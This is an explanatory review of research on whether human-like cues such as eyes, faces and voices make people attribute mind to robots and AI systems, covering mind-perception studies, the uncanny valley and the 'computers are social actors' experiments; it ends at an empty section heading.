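# Do human-like cues in robots and other embodied agents make people attribute too much mind to AI?

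## The question and its main terms

People attribute more mind to a humanoid robot when it has eyes. Researchers in Finland and Germany showed people pictures of the same robots with and without eyes, and people rated the versions with eyes as better able to think and control themselves, and better able to feel, according to Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025). An AI image generator created the robots, so there were no working machines whose abilities the eyes could have revealed.

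Psychologists use "mind attribution" or "mind perception" to mean judging or treating something as able to think, intend or feel. It is one part of anthropomorphism, the wider habit of ascribing human characteristics to nonhuman things. A human-likeness cue is a feature of look, voice, movement or wording that resembles a human one, such as eyes, a warm voice or a chatbot's use of "I". Such cues are common in embodied agents, systems that act through a robot body or an animated figure on a screen.

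People disagree about whether designers should add these cues. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, quotes Samuli Linnunsalo, one of the researchers on the eyes study, who holds that people and robots interact successfully only if people see mental abilities in the robot. Dolan also reports that some ethicists object that robot eyes create a false impression of consciousness and empathy. Both sides assume that the cues make people attribute mind to robots. They disagree about whether this is useful or deceptive, which depends partly on how much mind people attribute and how they act on it.

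### Agency and experience

The most common way of measuring attributed mind goes back to an online survey. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) presented people with 13 characters: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Each version of the survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, and respondents compared the characters on it two at a time. For pain, they judged which of the two was more capable of physical or emotional pain; for planning, which was more capable of making plans and working toward a goal; and for self-control, which could better restrain its desires, emotions or impulses.

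Gray and colleagues used 2,399 completed surveys to calculate each character's average score on each capacity. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies measurements that rise and fall together, and found two groups. Eleven capacities, most clearly hunger, fear and pain, made up experience, the perceived capacity to feel. The other seven, most clearly self-control, morality and memory, made up agency, the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%.

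Some capacities were related to both dimensions. The supplement to Gray and colleagues' survey lists how closely each capacity followed each dimension, with 1 being a perfect match. Consciousness scored 0.71 for experience and 0.69 for agency. Someone who calls a robot "conscious" could therefore mean that it feels things, that it thinks and remembers, or both.

Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that adults scored highest on both dimensions, while the infant had plenty of experience but little agency, and God had agency but little experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) reports that the dog scored high on experience and low on agency. Kismet's scores were closer to the reverse. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) puts Kismet's agency between that of the chimpanzee and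 that of the five-year-old, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman.

The description of Kismet that respondents read also included human-like cues. It presented a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and responds with gaze, facial expressions, posture and babble, and it used the pronoun "his". Respondents still rated the robot's capacity to feel close to a corpse's. The description may have raised its agency score, since communication and emotion recognition both count toward agency.

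This method only produces comparisons. It can show that people rank a robot below a dog on pain, but not how much pain they think the robot feels, if any. Ladak and colleagues avoided this limit by asking 975 US residents to rate 26 entities from 0 to 100, with two questions on agency (planning and self-control) and two on experience (pain and pleasure). An adult human averaged 94 for agency and 97 for experience. The 14 AI systems in the study, which included robots, chatbots and a self-driving car, ranged from 22 to 39 for agency and from 5 to 17 for experience. Jennie, a robotic puppy for companionship, had the lowest agency rating of the 14 and the highest experience rating, so a design can rank high on one dimension and low on the other.

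How much feeling people attribute to robots also varies with age. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told people a short story about a humanoid robot and scored their answers from 0 to 3. Adults gave the robot 1.79 for agency but only 0.34 for experience, barely more than they gave a toy bear. Children between 4 and 13 gave it 1.75 for experience, so the finding that people see almost no feeling in robots holds for adults but not for these children.

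Other psychologists divide the mind into three parts. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, mostly had each participant rate a single character on 40 capacities. The three parts they found were body (such as hunger and pain), heart (such as pride, guilt and knowing right from wrong) and mind (such as seeing, remembering and pursuing a goal). Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three, which he called affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction.

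Agency and experience matter for moral status because people link them to different moral judgements. In the 2007 survey, reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with its perceived experience (0.85) than with its perceived agency (0.26), while the view that it deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with perceived agency (0.82) than with perceived experience (0.22).

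All of these ratings are explicit measures, in which people report what they think. With implicit measures, researchers infer it from reaction times, behaviour or brain activity. The distinction matters because people may give a sensible answer on a questionnaire and react differently when a robot is in front of them. Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) tried to capture both in *Mind Perception at Play*. They sat 160 people in front of a screen that turned transparent for six seconds at a time, while a human actor or a humanoid robot behind it waved, saluted or mimed an activity such as jogging. The participants then classed what they had seen as high or low in agency. Their answers did not differ significantly between the robot and the human, but they took longer to answer about the robot.

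That delay could be a sign of doubt that doesn't show in the answers, or it could just reflect that robots are less familiar. Pekçetin and colleagues recorded each participant's mouse path as a further sign of hesitation, and on agency the paths did not differ significantly between robot and human. Implicit measures avoid some of the problems of self-report, but they also have to be interpreted.

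### Two traditions that began with other problems

Much of the debate about human-like machines draws on two older ideas, and neither is a theory of how much mind people attribute.

"Computers are social actors", or CASA, is the claim that people apply social rules to machines that give social cues. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed it in the 1990s to explain why people who know that a computer is a machine still treat it with some of the politeness they would show a person. For instance, they rate a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating. Nass and colleagues explained this response as mindless, meaning that a cue such as a voice or a polite phrase sets off a familiar social script, which the person follows automatically without believing that the machine has a mind. But CASA researchers measure social behaviour, which is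 also consistent with another explanation. Banks and Li point out that the cue may prompt people to assume a mind, and that this assumption may then guide how they act.

The uncanny valley is the proposed drop in liking, and rise in eeriness, for figures that look almost but not fully human. Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, described it in a 1970 essay, available in an authorized translation as Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. Mori graphed affinity, or warmth toward a figure, against the figure's human likeness. An industrial robot sits near the origin, since it looks little like a person and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up a first hill. The curve then falls below zero. Mori's example at the bottom is a prosthetic hand that people take for a real one until they shake it and feel a cold, limp grip.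 As likeness increases further, the curve climbs again, up to a healthy living person. Mori also thought that movement would exaggerate the whole curve, so that a lifelike hand becomes more disturbing once its fingers move.

Mori wanted to explain why making a robot more human does not always make it more appealing. He advised designers to stop at the first peak in appeal or to pursue a nonhuman design. He gave the example of glasses, which look nothing like eyeballs yet people find attractive. In *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, MacDorman (2025) reads Mori's essay as favouring humanoid robots, which have a roughly human form, over androids, which imitate people closely and risk looking eerie.

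Mori based the graph on personal experience and conjecture, as Mara, Appel and Gnambs note in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*. Researchers who test it usually ask people how human-like a robot seems and how likable or eerie it is. Mara and colleagues combined 49 studies that used one popular questionnaire and found that liking rose with human likeness from the low to the middle part of the scale. Too few of the studies used very human-like robots to show whether liking then falls. The questionnaire has a scale called "anthropomorphism", which Mara and colleagues use to measure how human-like the robot seems. A high score on this scale does not establish that people think the robot has thoughts or feelings.

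Neither line of research began as an attempt to measure attributed mind. A person can thank a voice assistant out of habit, or recoil from Mori's prosthetic hand, presumably without believing that the hand can think. Politeness or eeriness may still depend on seeing a mind in the machine. Testing this requires a separate measure of attributed mind in the same people, because their behavior or unease alone does not show what they believed about the machine.

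### Four questions in one

Asking whether human-like cues make people attribute too much mind to AI means asking several things at once, and they can have different answers.

Whether human-like cues make people attribute more mind to an agent is a causal question, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change one cue and keep everything else the same. The effect may differ between a face and a voice, between attributions of agency and of experience, and between a picture of a robot and a robot in the room.

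Over-attribution means attributing more mind to a system than the evidence about it warrants. Showing it requires both a rating of how much mind people attribute and a standard for what the system can actually do or feel. Suppose a furry body and a whimper raised a robot's score for experience, the capacity to feel, from 5 to 17 out of 100. The cues would have had an effect, but most people would still be saying that the robot feels very little, and whether 17 is too high depends on whether the robot feels anything at all. Agency raises a different problem, because a robot that finds its own way around a building does plan in some sense, so attributing some agency to it is accurate.

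People who attribute a mind to a machine need not trust it, and trust doesn't require attributing a mind. The owner of a robotic puppy may see feelings in it without relying on it for anything important, while drivers follow a navigation system without supposing that it has a mind. If the two do go together, it also matters whether trust depends on perceived agency, perceived experience or a good record of accuracy.

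**Does avoiding human likeness prevent the problem?** An expressive non-human-like design signals a machine's states through motion, light, sound or an invented form, without copying a human face or body. Mori recommended nonhuman designs to avoid eeriness, but a design that puts people at ease could still lead them to see a mind in it. People clearly don't need a human form to do so. Charlie the spaniel scored high on experience in the 2007 survey, and the AI system with the highest experience score in Ladak and colleagues' study looked like a puppy.

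## The case that a human-like appearance raises attributed mind

A human form could make people see more mind in something, although their ratings of dogs and a robotic puppy show that they can see a mind without one. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo offered an explanation in their 2007 theory of anthropomorphism. They proposed that how much people humanise a thing depends on how readily it brings to mind what they know about humans, how much they want to predict its behaviour, and how much they want company.

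### Why looking human should matter

A human-like appearance prompts people to draw on what they know about humans, according to the reasoning in *Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008). People learn about themselves and other humans early in life, and in more detail than they learn about animals or machines. When they have to guess what goes on inside an unfamiliar thing, they fall back on what goes on inside a person, and they do this more readily if the thing looks or moves like one. For instance, a hummingbird seems more deliberate and thoughtful when a film slows it down to human speed.

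The wish to predict and the wish for company depend more on the observer and the situation. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, review evidence that people see more mind in agents whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that lonely people are more likely to explain a machine's behaviour by attributing intentions to it. The same face could therefore have a large effect on one person and hardly any on another. The theory predicts that, other things being equal, people will on average attribute more mind to an agent that looks more human.

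Martini and colleagues describe this effect using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance. If a person looks at a red apple, an observer may take the intentional stance and suppose that the person is hungry and wants to eat it. If a machine turns its camera to the same apple, the observer is more likely to take the design stance and suppose that someone programmed it to pick out red objects. A human-like look would make the intentional stance more tempting, even if the machine did exactly the same thing.

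Eyes may well lead people to attribute a mind, because they show where a person's attention is. Dolan reports that, according to some theories of attention, people assume a mind wherever they see attention directed at something. Malle, in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, argues that people anthropomorphize by making selective inferences from particular cues, and that even infants and children infer agency from eyes. Martini and colleagues cite work by Christine Looser and Thalia Wheatley, who morphed puppet faces into human ones and found that people got more information from the eyes than from the skin or nose about whether a face was alive.

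But a robot's eyes may not have all the effects that human eyes do. *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* (Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, 2022) found that human gaze helped people predict actions, while robotic gaze did not. In an earlier experiment by Wiese, people followed the same robot's gaze more readily when they believed its eye movements came from a human rather than a program, so part of the effect came from what they believed about the eyes.

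### Adding eyes or a face

The most direct test is a study announced by Tampere University, in which Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster changed only each robot's eyes. Their 48 pictures showed robots with adult or child proportions and with moulded or screen faces. Two hundred adults from English-speaking Western countries each saw 24 of the pictures and answered four questions about each robot on a scale from one to nine. The questions covered topics such as self-control and fear and, according to heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes*, telling right from wrong and being conscious.

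Eyes raised the ratings of agency and experience more for the childlike robots than for the adult ones. Robots with screens scored slightly higher than robots with moulded faces. Hietanen and his co-authors suspect this is because people associate screens with advanced computing. If so, a cue unrelated to looking human also raises attributed mind.

Dolan gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear whether people attributed a lot of feeling to the robots with eyes or very little.

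Hietanen and his co-authors gave another 100 people an implicit association test, in which participants sort pictures and words as fast as they can. If people pair the word "emotional" with robots that have eyes faster than with eyeless robots, researchers infer that they associate eyes with emotion. Fifty-one participants sorted words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and 49 sorted words about experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Both groups associated eyes with more mind. Linnunsalo told Dolan that the agreement between the two experiments suggests an effect "deeply rooted in human social cognition".

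The test makes it less likely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but it's weaker evidence about what people believe about robots. Most people have always seen eyes on creatures that feel, so they might more easily associate a word like "emotional" with any picture that contains eyes, whatever they believe about the thing pictured. Like the 2007 survey, the test also produces only comparisons, so it can't show that people think either kind of robot feels anything.

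It is also unclear whether eyes raise the ratings or a blank face lowers them. Among people with a strong interest in new technology, eyeless faces produced an especially sharp drop in associations with feeling. The researchers suggest that these people already expected modern robots to have some capacity to feel, and that the missing eyes conflicted with that expectation. A humanoid head without eyes is odd, so a robot with no head might have been a fairer baseline.

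*Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) used a baseline of that kind with a real robot. Thirty people, mostly students, each met a wheeled healthcare robot three times. Each time, it entered the room, greeted them, talked them through putting on a cuff, measured their blood pressure and told them the result. Only the screen changed between meetings. It showed a realistic moving face made from a photograph of a student, the same face with a silver metallic surface and blank holes for eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot". The order of the screens varied from person to person.

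After each visit, the participants rated the robot's agency (thinking, recognising emotions, communicating) and experience (pleasure, pain, consciousness). They rated it significantly higher on both dimensions when it had either face than when it had only written words. Ratings for the realistic and silver faces did not differ significantly on either dimension, although the difference in experience was fairly close to significant (p = .072). Participants also rated how alive the robot seemed from 0 to 100, and the averages were 20 with no face, 31 with the silver face and 41 with the realistic one. One participant found the faceless version in some ways more honest because nothing about it suggested there was a person inside.

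The robot did the same job in the same way each time, so this is good evidence that a face by itself can raise attributed mind. Eyes are not strictly necessary, since the silver face had only holes in their place. But both faces moved their lips in time with the speech, so Broadbent and colleagues added some human-like movement along with the human-like look. The participants also knew they were comparing three versions of one robot, because the researchers had told them the aim was to find out which one people preferred. This may have led them to look for differences and rate accordingly. Ratings from people who each met only one version would be a fairer guide to how much a face matters.

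### A steady rise or a threshold

Krach and colleagues found that attributed mind rose steadily with human likeness, rather than only once a machine looked quite human. Twenty young men played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate and each player's points depend on both choices. The men believed they were playing against four opponents in turn: a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed keys, a child-sized robot called BARTHOC Jr. with a face and hands, and a man. They met all four across a table and then played from inside a brain scanner. In fact, a random sequence produced every opponent's moves.

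Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction and the medial frontal cortex rose with the opponent's human-likeness, from the laptop to the Lego arms to BARTHOC Jr. to the man. Neuroscientists associate both regions with working out what others think. The men also rated the more human-like opponents as more intelligent and more fun to play. But they played similarly against every opponent, choosing the competitive move about 60% of the time and taking about the same time to decide.

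Some participants treated BARTHOC Jr. as a rival. During the briefing they talked to it or insulted it, and one complained that it always knew what he was playing. After the scan a few waved to it. Nobody did this with the laptop or the Lego arms.

Krach and colleagues attribute the differences in the ratings to appearance because every opponent played at random. But BARTHOC Jr. also gave social signals through its behaviour. The researchers had programmed it to turn, during pauses, towards whichever opponent was playing or towards the participant, so it seemed to follow the game, while the Lego arms only pressed keys. Krach and colleagues also note that the temporo-parietal junction responds to human-like movement and gaze, and that participants may have been picturing their opponents pressing the keys. The activity in the scans could therefore partly reflect what the men had seen the robots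 do, rather than a judgement about their minds.

The straight line also depends on the choice of opponents. The opponent at the top end was a real man, whom the participants knew to have a mind, and the analysis treated the four opponents as equally spaced steps. With four opponents and 20 participants, a bend in the line would be hard to detect.

Martini and colleagues looked directly for a bend in the relationship between human-like appearance and attributed mind. They took photographs of a mechanical-looking robot head, a smoother humanoid robot head and a human face. They used morphing software to blend the first into the second, and the second into the third, in steps of 10%. Then 160 online workers rated each face from 1 to 7 on five questions, including how alive it looked, how much it looked like it had a mind, and whether it would feel pain if it fell on hard ground.

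Attributed mind barely changed between the two robots. Somewhere past the humanoid robot, once the images began to include human features, it started to climb steeply. Martini and colleagues described this with a model made of two straight lines, in which *x* is an image's place in the series:

rating = *a* + *bx* if *x* is below *d*

rating = *e* + *cx* if *x* is at or above *d*

Here *a* and *e* set the height of each line, *b* and *c* are the slopes, and *d* is the breakpoint where the first line ends and the second begins. For the question about having a mind, *b* was 0.03 and *c* was 0.44, so the ten steps from the mechanical robot to the humanoid one added about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, while eight steps on the steeper line added about 3.5. Across the five questions, the breakpoint was at about 25% human.

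A second experiment, with 158 workers, 39 questions and images in 20% steps, produced the same overall pattern. Martini and colleagues conclude that people judge in two stages. They first decide whether the thing could have a mind at all, and extra human-likeness makes no difference until they decide it could. They then judge what sort of mind it has, and each further human feature affects that judgment.

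This would matter to designers, because they could make a robot considerably more humanoid without making people attribute more mind to it. The data support the overall shape better than they support a true threshold. In the first experiment, a smooth curve fitted almost exactly as well as the two lines. The curve scored 74.1 and the lines 73.8 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits with a penalty for complexity (lower is better). In the second experiment, the two lines fitted clearly better, scoring 74 against the curve's 142. But the break came at about 50% human, compared with 25% in the first experiment, although the images came from the same series. Martini and colleagues suggest that people apply a stricter standard when the questions are more specific, or when they have fewer images to compare. In either case, the threshold depends partly on how researchers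 ask.

In the second experiment, the slope before the break was reliably above zero for seven of the eight groups of questions, though it was very small compared with the slope after the break.

Martini and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the bend may simply reflect their use of three source pictures. They morphed the mechanical robot into the humanoid robot, and then the humanoid robot into the human, because images morphed directly from the mechanical robot to the human would not have looked like any kind of agent. This explanation is plausible because the first step mainly added a shell that covered the wiring and made the face oval, whereas the second brought in parts of a photograph of a real person. A face that is 80% a real person's photograph may just look like a person, and a high rating for "looks like it has a mind" would then be a correct reading of the picture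 rather than a mistake about a machine.

### Why eyes could matter where other robot features do not

The eyes study and the morphing study changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Hietanen and his co-authors used only robots and found that a single feature, the eyes, raised both attributed agency and attributed experience. Martini and colleagues found almost no change from one robot to another, but every image in their morphing series was a face, and a smoother casing may do little to suggest a mind. If eyes are the cue that matters, we would expect attributed mind to stay flat across part of a series in which every image is already a face.

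The studies also differed in what people rated. Workers in the morphing experiments rated robots and a human being on the same seven-point scale. Anyone who keeps the top of the scale for the human has little room to separate one robot from another near the bottom. Raters who see only robots can spread their answers more widely, so the same small difference in opinion may produce a larger difference in numbers. And with 200 people rating 24 pictures each, even a slight effect of eyes could be statistically reliable. Eyes may produce a real but modest increase that would look nearly flat on a graph that extends to a human's rating.

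Evidence from children also suggests that attributed mind can vary among robots that don't look much like people. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) showed Italian children aged five, seven and nine a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots. One was NAO, a small humanoid with legs, hands and a fairly detailed face. The other was Robovie, which has wheels, arms without hands, and a more abstract head. The children answered 25 yes-or-no questions about what each could perceive, feel, want, imagine and know. Seven- and nine-year-olds attributed more mental states to NAO than to Robovie, while five-year-olds attributed a lot to both. Neither robot looks much like a person, so on a strict threshold account the older children should have treated them the same. However, NAO and Robovie differ in several ways, so the study can't show which feature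 made the difference.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, studied attributed mind without asking people about it directly. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots from ABOT, a collection of pictures of 251 real robots scored for human-likeness from 0 to 100. Toyota's Human Support Robot, essentially a machine with a single gripping arm, scores about 10. NAO scores 46, and Nadine, an android that closely imitates a woman, scores 97. Each participant read about ten household actions, such as separating light laundry from dark, and wrote down the explanation they would expect from the robot.

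Kopecka and Such then sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a mental capacity. The share that did was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for NAO and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between implying a mental capacity and the robot's human-likeness was statistically significant but weak (0.18). Participants were also more likely to mention sensors and scanning when they explained the Toyota robot's actions.

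The three-factor theory predicts this order, but the differences are small compared with the level all three robots reached. The pattern is also nearly the reverse of the morphing result, since most of the increase came between the Toyota robot and NAO, and the much larger change in appearance from NAO to Nadine added only two points. Kopecka and Such think their results may differ from those of Martini and colleagues because people spontaneously treat even a plain robot as having a mind (implicit attribution) and become cautious only when asked directly (explicit attribution). They also note that they introduced the robots as working autonomously around the house, which may have suggested some ability to perceive and plan, whatever the robot looked like.

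The way the researchers sorted the answers probably matters as well. They counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because it implies that the robot could perceive the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire. People might say much the same about a thermostat or an irrigation timer without believing that it perceives or wants anything. Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned a feeling. The high baseline therefore shows that people explain a robot's actions by its goals and surroundings, which is often the most useful way to explain them. It is weak evidence that people think the robot has an inner life.

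### Which features go with which capacities

Much of the earlier research treated human-likeness as a single scale from low to high. Malle (2018) uses the ABOT collection in *What People See in a Robot* to argue that it has three dimensions. Malle and his collaborators listed 16 features, such as arms, eyelashes and a mouth, and had 1,216 people judge which robots had them. A statistical analysis sorted the features that tend to occur together into three groups, one for each dimension. Body features include the torso, arms, hands and legs. Facial features include the head, eyes and mouth. Surface features include skin, hair, eyelashes, eyebrows, the nose, clothing and signs of gender. The three dimensions together predict 80% of the differences in how human-like people judge the robots to be.

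Malle chose 24 of the robots and had 510 people each rate the mental capacities of one. The more human-like robots scored higher on all three kinds of capacity that Malle distinguishes. The correlation with human-likeness was 0.60 for affect (feelings such as pain and joy), 0.52 for social and moral thinking, and 0.49 for reality interaction (abilities such as perceiving and remembering). With only 24 robots, the gap between 0.60 and 0.49 could easily be due to chance. But the ratings are useful evidence on the threshold question because the robots are real designs that range from a desktop gadget to near-perfect androids.

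Malle concludes that people infer specific mental capacities from specific dimensions of appearance. Existing robots are not ideal for working out which dimensions suggest which capacities. None of the 24 robots has human-like skin and hair without a clear face, because hardly anyone builds robots like that, so the effect of skin is hard to separate from the effect of the face. Robots also differ in size, colour and apparent purpose, and any of these could influence the ratings.

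Experiments that change one feature can separate these effects better. In the Finnish and German study, eyes increased how much agency and experience people attributed, and a face on a screen did the same in Broadbent's study. In an experiment with videos of a robot called Kaspar, seeing its face rather than the back of its head increased attributed experience but not agency.

The second morphing experiment shows more fully how ratings of different capacities change along the series. The table gives ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, at 20% steps along the series, for four of the eight groups of questions.

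| Capacity | Rating of the mechanical robot | Rise per step before the break | Rise per step after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skills | 2.71 | 0.09 | 1.39 |
| Agency | 2.47 | 0.06 | 1.58 |
| Goals and preferences | 1.99 | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| Emotions | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.89 |

People attributed more thinking than feeling to the mechanical robot, which fits Schein and Gray's observation in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* that people generally expect robots to have agency but not experience. Once human features appeared, attributions of emotion rose fastest and attributions of cognitive skill slowest. In the first experiment, attributions of pain also rose faster than attributions of conversational skill. Martini and colleagues suggest that people may think a thing needs something like skin to feel pain.

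Part of this has a less interesting explanation. Nearly everyone agrees that humans think and feel, so the ratings for every capacity have to end up high at the human end of the series. If the robot starts lower on a capacity, the ratings for that capacity will rise more steeply even if human features have no special effect on it. The starting ratings are more informative about robots as they are. Before any human features appeared, the ratings for emotions were close to the bottom of the scale, where 1 means "definitely not", and they stayed there when the robot was made to look more humanoid.

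### Pictures, samples and first impressions

Most of these experiments used still pictures, and Linnunsalo acknowledged to Dolan that the eyes study can't show how far its effects extend to robots that move or speak. Pictures could understate or overstate the effect of eyes. A real robot that turns its eyes towards someone might seem far more aware than a photograph does, but one that stares past the person it is talking to might seem no more aware than a robot without eyes. Broadbent and colleagues and Krach and colleagues used physical robots, and both found that the more human-like versions did better, but the studies had only 30 and 20 participants respectively, nearly all young adults.

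The samples are also mostly Western. Dolan notes that cultures regard direct eye contact differently, which could change what a robot's eyes convey. Kopecka and Such advise against applying their results outside the UK. Little is settled about how other populations would respond. In *A cross-cultural comparison on implicit and explicit attitudes toward artificial agents*, Diana describes much confusion in research on cultural differences in attitudes to robots and avatars, and notes that nearly all of it used questionnaires.

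All of these are also first impressions, or close to it. Even Broadbent's participants met the robot only three times, for a blood pressure reading. Broadbent and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected too much of a robot lowered their expectations after using it, while those who expected too little raised them. That research concerned abilities, which a user can check by giving the robot a task. Whether a robot feels anything is much harder to check, so an impression of feeling from its face could last longer.

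## The case that people treat machines socially without believing they have minds

After their brain scans, a few of the men in Krach and colleagues' experiment waved to the robot they thought they had been playing against. The wave could mean that they saw a mind in the robot, or only that they were following a social habit. Researchers in the CASA tradition think people follow such habits around machines even when they are sure the machine has no mind. If that is right, a wave, a thank-you or an insult is weak evidence of how much mind someone attributes to a machine.

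In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford University, Nass (1992) described experiments in which experienced computer users judged computers by rules they would normally apply to people, such as the rule that praise for someone else is more convincing than praise for oneself. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports that minimal social cues were enough to make people apply this rule to computers, and that people treated different voices as different agents. In 1992 Nass still called this behaviour "anthropomorphism", but he and his colleagues later rejected that description for reasons that are central to the CASA position.

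### The politeness experiment

People usually answer more kindly when a teacher asks "How did I do?" than when somebody else asks about the teacher. In 1994, Nass and colleagues published an experiment testing whether people show computers the same courtesy. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in detail and repeats it with new participants.

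The original participants were 30 Stanford undergraduates who used computers every day. Each began with a tutoring session, in which a desktop computer showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. They marked how much they already knew about each one. The experimenter told them that the computer was choosing facts to suit their knowledge, so that they would feel they were interacting with it, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.

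The computer then gave a multiple-choice test with 12 questions. Afterwards it went through the answers one at a time, told every student that the same eight were right, and praised its own teaching. In one message, it said that it had provided very useful facts for a question and had therefore "performed extremely well". This self-praise made it obvious that a polite evaluation would be a positive one.

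Finally, the students rated how well adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair" described the tutoring and the scoring. Ten did this on the computer they had been using, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less. Nass and colleagues took this as a further sign of politeness, because honest opinions tend to vary more than white lies.

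Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, also found that ratings on paper were less positive than those on the same computer. They found the same pattern in a second study, in which 30 people used computers that spoke.

The first computer had almost no human-like cues. It showed no pictures of people or characters and made no sounds. It called itself "this computer" instead of "I" and never used language that suggested a self or emotions. But it used words, responded to the student and did a teacher's job. If that was enough to make people polite, a social response does not require a face, a voice or the word "I", though such cues may add to it.

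Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, also used a minimal set of cues to give computers a dominant or submissive personality. They report that the 48 participants responded to these personalities as people respond to similar human ones.

### Computers as teammates

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested a more cooperative relationship. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a quart of water and a cosmetic mirror, by their importance for surviving in a desert. The students then exchanged views about each item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking was the student's own, systematically rearranged so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement.

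The researchers told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were working as individuals. They also told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

The shared evaluation affected all seven measures, while the team name had no significant effect on any of them. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team and saw the computer as more similar to themselves. They also rated its information as better and friendlier, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's.

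Some of this has a practical explanation, since people who will share a computer's grade have good reason to consider its advice, though that doesn't explain why they found the same text friendlier. But the team name didn't produce these effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that superficial cues trigger social habits. A name is a very superficial cue, and earlier researchers had found that team labels influence people who work with other people. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only if it makes people feel that they depend on one another.

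### Why politeness might not involve a mind

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and mindlessness*, review these and similar experiments. In one experiment, people thought a television set showed better content when they believed it was a specialist set, used for only one type of programme. Nass and Moon argue that neither anthropomorphism nor a deliberate choice to act socially can explain such findings.

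Nass and Moon define anthropomorphism as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics". Their argument relies on the finding that participants behaved politely towards computers but denied that computers warranted such treatment. If participants had sincerely believed that the computer had feelings, they could have given that as their reason. Nass and Moon conclude that people were instead following a social script and overlooking the many signs that they were dealing with a machine.

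Byron Reeves and Nass had suggested an evolutionary reason for this in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. For nearly all of human history, anything that showed rich social behaviour was a living creature, usually a person. People therefore evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour, but no separate reactions to things that only seem social.

The students' social responses in the teammate experiment differed from shouting at a car, which people do briefly and knowingly, and which many people never do. The responses lasted through a session of about 50 minutes, and the researchers could predict them from theory. According to Nass and colleagues, the students were also unaware of responding socially.

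If this argument is right, researchers studying human-like cues cannot infer that people believe a machine has a mind from how socially they treat it. Suppose a company gives its app a warm voice and finds that users say "please" more often. The voice has changed their behaviour, but the company has learned nothing about whether they think the app has feelings. Nor can it treat the politeness as an implicit measure of a belief they deny on questionnaires.

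The argument is weak where it infers from people's denials that they don't attribute minds to machines. That inference holds only if attributing a mind is always a considered belief. *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022) points out that later psychologists, including Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, describe anthropomorphism as at least partly automatic. A student could briefly feel that the computer would mind a bad review, act on that feeling, and then sincerely deny believing it.

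Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Sundar that roughly fits this pattern. Participants denied treating an interactive website as human-like but still attributed personal characteristics to it. But Reeves and Nass themselves wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which seems to describe people briefly accepting the machine as a social being more than treating it socially without that assumption.

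Researchers have tried to separate automatic from considered responses, with mixed results. Lee (2010), reviewed by Xu and colleagues, studied how people respond to flattery from computers. Flattery from a cartoon character worked no better than flattery in plain text, though it should have if people consciously saw the computer as human-like. People with less attention to spare became more suspicious of the computer's feedback, whereas a mindless response should have made them easier to flatter.

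Xu and colleagues used responses from 834 people to map how much technologies differed in trustworthiness and in social presence, the sense of being with another social being. They found that mindlessness explained these differences better than mindful processing did. This supports Nass and Moon's claim that people respond socially to machines automatically. But people can also automatically feel that someone is there, so the finding does not show that they respond without attributing a mind.

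### A failed replication

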